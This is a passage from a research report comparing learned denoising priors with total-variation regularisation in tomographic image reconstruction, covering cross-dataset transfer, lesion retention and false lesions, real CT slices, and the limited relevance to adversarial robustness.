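Both methods were carefully tuned. For the learned prior, a program tried at least 88 combinations of denoising strength and number of iterations on 100 validation images. For TV, it tried 17 weights. The plug-and-play method also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so Abo Oraig added a version of TV with the same constraint. This reduced the learned prior's lead on handwritten digits by 0.48 dB, from 3.84 to 3.36 dB, so the original baseline had been slightly unfair to TV.

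The table gives the learned prior's PSNR minus the constrained TV's. Three denoisers were trained on MNIST digits and three on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The settings stayed fixed when the test images changed. The phantom is a standard artificial test image made of ellipses.

| Test images | Denoisers trained on digits | Denoisers trained on clothing |
|---|---|---|
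| Digits | +3.36 | +1.44 |
| Letters | +1.72 | +0.38 |
| Clothing | −3.13 | +2.17 |
| Phantom | −4.55 | −0.05 |

The clothing-trained prior beat TV by 2.2 dB on clothing images, or about 40% less squared error. Its advantage was smaller on digits and letters, and it did very slightly worse than TV on the phantom. The digit-trained prior had a larger advantage on digits but did far worse than TV on clothing and the phantom.

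Tuning selected the same denoising strength and number of iterations for both priors, so the reversal on clothing must come from what the denoisers had learned. None of the 45 settings Abo Oraig tried made a digit-trained denoiser as accurate as TV on clothing. It is less clear why the clothing-trained prior transfers better. Digits are almost purely black and white, while clothing and the phantom contain intermediate greys, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar shapes from that of unfamiliar brightness.

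On images of clothing, 93% of the digit-trained prior's additional error over TV was in components that the measurements determine reasonably well. The denoiser had therefore altered information that the scan supplied, whereas one might expect a wrong prior to do harm mainly where the measurements provide little information.

Changes to the measurements did less damage. When the assumed scanning angles had random errors with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, the learned prior lost 1.8 dB on digits and the unconstrained TV lost 1.0 dB, but the learned prior still led by 3 dB.

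### Missing and false lesions

PSNR averages over all pixels, so a small lesion may hardly affect it. Abo Oraig therefore added faint bright spots to the small images and compared the reconstructions with and without them. In the table, detection is the share of images in which the contrast at the spot's position is higher when the spot is present, so guessing would give 0.5. Retention is the share of the spot's contrast that survives reconstruction. False lesions are spot-like features that appear in reconstructions of images without an added spot and match nothing in the true image. The figures are for one of eight spot types, and each cell gives the result for constrained TV first and the learned prior second.

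| Denoisers trained on | Test images | Detection | Retention | False lesions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 0.90 / 0.69 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| Digits | Clothing | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.99 | 0.09 / 0.43 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.22 | 0.025 / 0.005 |

On familiar images, the learned prior was more accurate overall but removed most of the lesion, presumably because digits and clothes rarely contain isolated spots. On unfamiliar images, the digit-trained prior produced many false lesions, while unconstrained TV produced only 0.03 per image. The digit-trained prior's high lesion retention on these images is not reassuring, because false contrast may account for part of it.

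TV can also create false lesions. On clothing images, constrained TV produced 0.48 false lesions per image for the smallest and faintest spots, compared with 0.38 for the learned prior. The learned prior did worse than constrained TV for the other seven types of spot.

### Real CT slices

For the final experiments, Abo Oraig trained a new denoiser on 8,960 LoDoPaB-CT slices and tested it on slices from 40 other patients. The slices are real, but the test measurements were simulated with Poisson noise, which describes the random arrival of photons. The tests covered nine conditions, combining three different numbers of angles with three radiation doses.

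The learned prior had no consistent advantage in accuracy. Its PSNR ranged from 0.93 dB below that of a long-running TV reconstruction to 0.33 dB above it, and was significantly better in three conditions and significantly worse in four. A 17-layer denoiser, tested at 60 angles, did no better. Starting the iterations from the TV solution helped, but the result never exceeded the long-running TV reconstruction by more than 0.49 dB, and in some conditions the tuned denoiser had almost no effect.

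The earlier pattern reversed for lesion detection, where the learned prior detected added lesions better than the long-running TV in all nine conditions. The difference was significant in six. TV, tuned for PSNR, had smoothed many lesions away. The learned prior was never significantly better than filtered back-projection, a direct inversion with some smoothing, whose PSNR was about 1 dB lower. On lesion-free slices, the learned prior produced significantly more false spots than TV in three conditions and significantly fewer in three.

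Abo Oraig also tested the CT-trained prior on artificial patterns of ellipses, rectangles and stripes, which suit TV. The prior did worse than TV in all six conditions, but by no more than 0.75 dB.

These results are exploratory. Abo Oraig did not choose a main comparison in advance and added several analyses after seeing earlier results. In an initial comparison, tuned on only six slices, the learned prior was 0.85 dB behind TV at full dose. With 20 tuning slices and a better starting image, the gap fell to 0.17 dB.

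### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used LoDoPaB-CT, but Hertrich and colleagues found a clear advantage for learned regularisers and Abo Oraig did not. The amount of noise matters more than the noise model, though the model is a possible explanation because the 2025 study used Gaussian noise and the 2026 CT experiments used Poisson noise. When Abo Oraig switched from Gaussian to Poisson noise on the small images, the learned prior's lead over the unconstrained TV on digits hardly changed, from 3.8 to 3.7 dB at a similar noise level. With no noise, the constrained TV beat the digit-trained prior by at least 5 dB, even on digits.

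The choice of learned method probably explains part of the disagreement. In the 2025 study, the method most similar to Abo Oraig's is the plug-and-play denoiser. Trained on CT images, it beat TV by 1.1 dB, while the best deep networks beat TV by 2.7 dB. The two studies also used different versions of TV and tuned it differently, and neither isolates the cause of the disagreement.

### What carries over to classification

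The dependence on matching images is a concern for anyone using a learned prior to make a classifier robust. Most such experiments train the prior and test the classifier on the same dataset, the condition that favoured the learned prior here. Kozyra and Reinert suspected a similar mismatch when their score penalty did harm in combination with padded crops. The 2025 results suggest that a small, generic prior is less vulnerable to this problem than one that has learned the details of a single dataset.

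The accuracy gains in reconstruction do not carry over to adversarial robustness, because the prior has a different role in each task. A reconstruction program checks each result against largely reliable measurements. A classifier under attack receives a picture that someone has deliberately altered, so a term that rewards fidelity to that picture would help preserve the perturbation. A slightly wrong grey value may also be harmless in a scan, but an equally small change in a classifier's scores can switch the label.

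Tests with random noise or new image types do not show what an attacker could achieve by searching for harmful perturbations. Abo Oraig cites a study by Antun and colleagues that used such a search on reconstruction networks. Tiny perturbations caused severe artefacts in the learned methods, but not in the examples that used TV and similar hand-designed priors.
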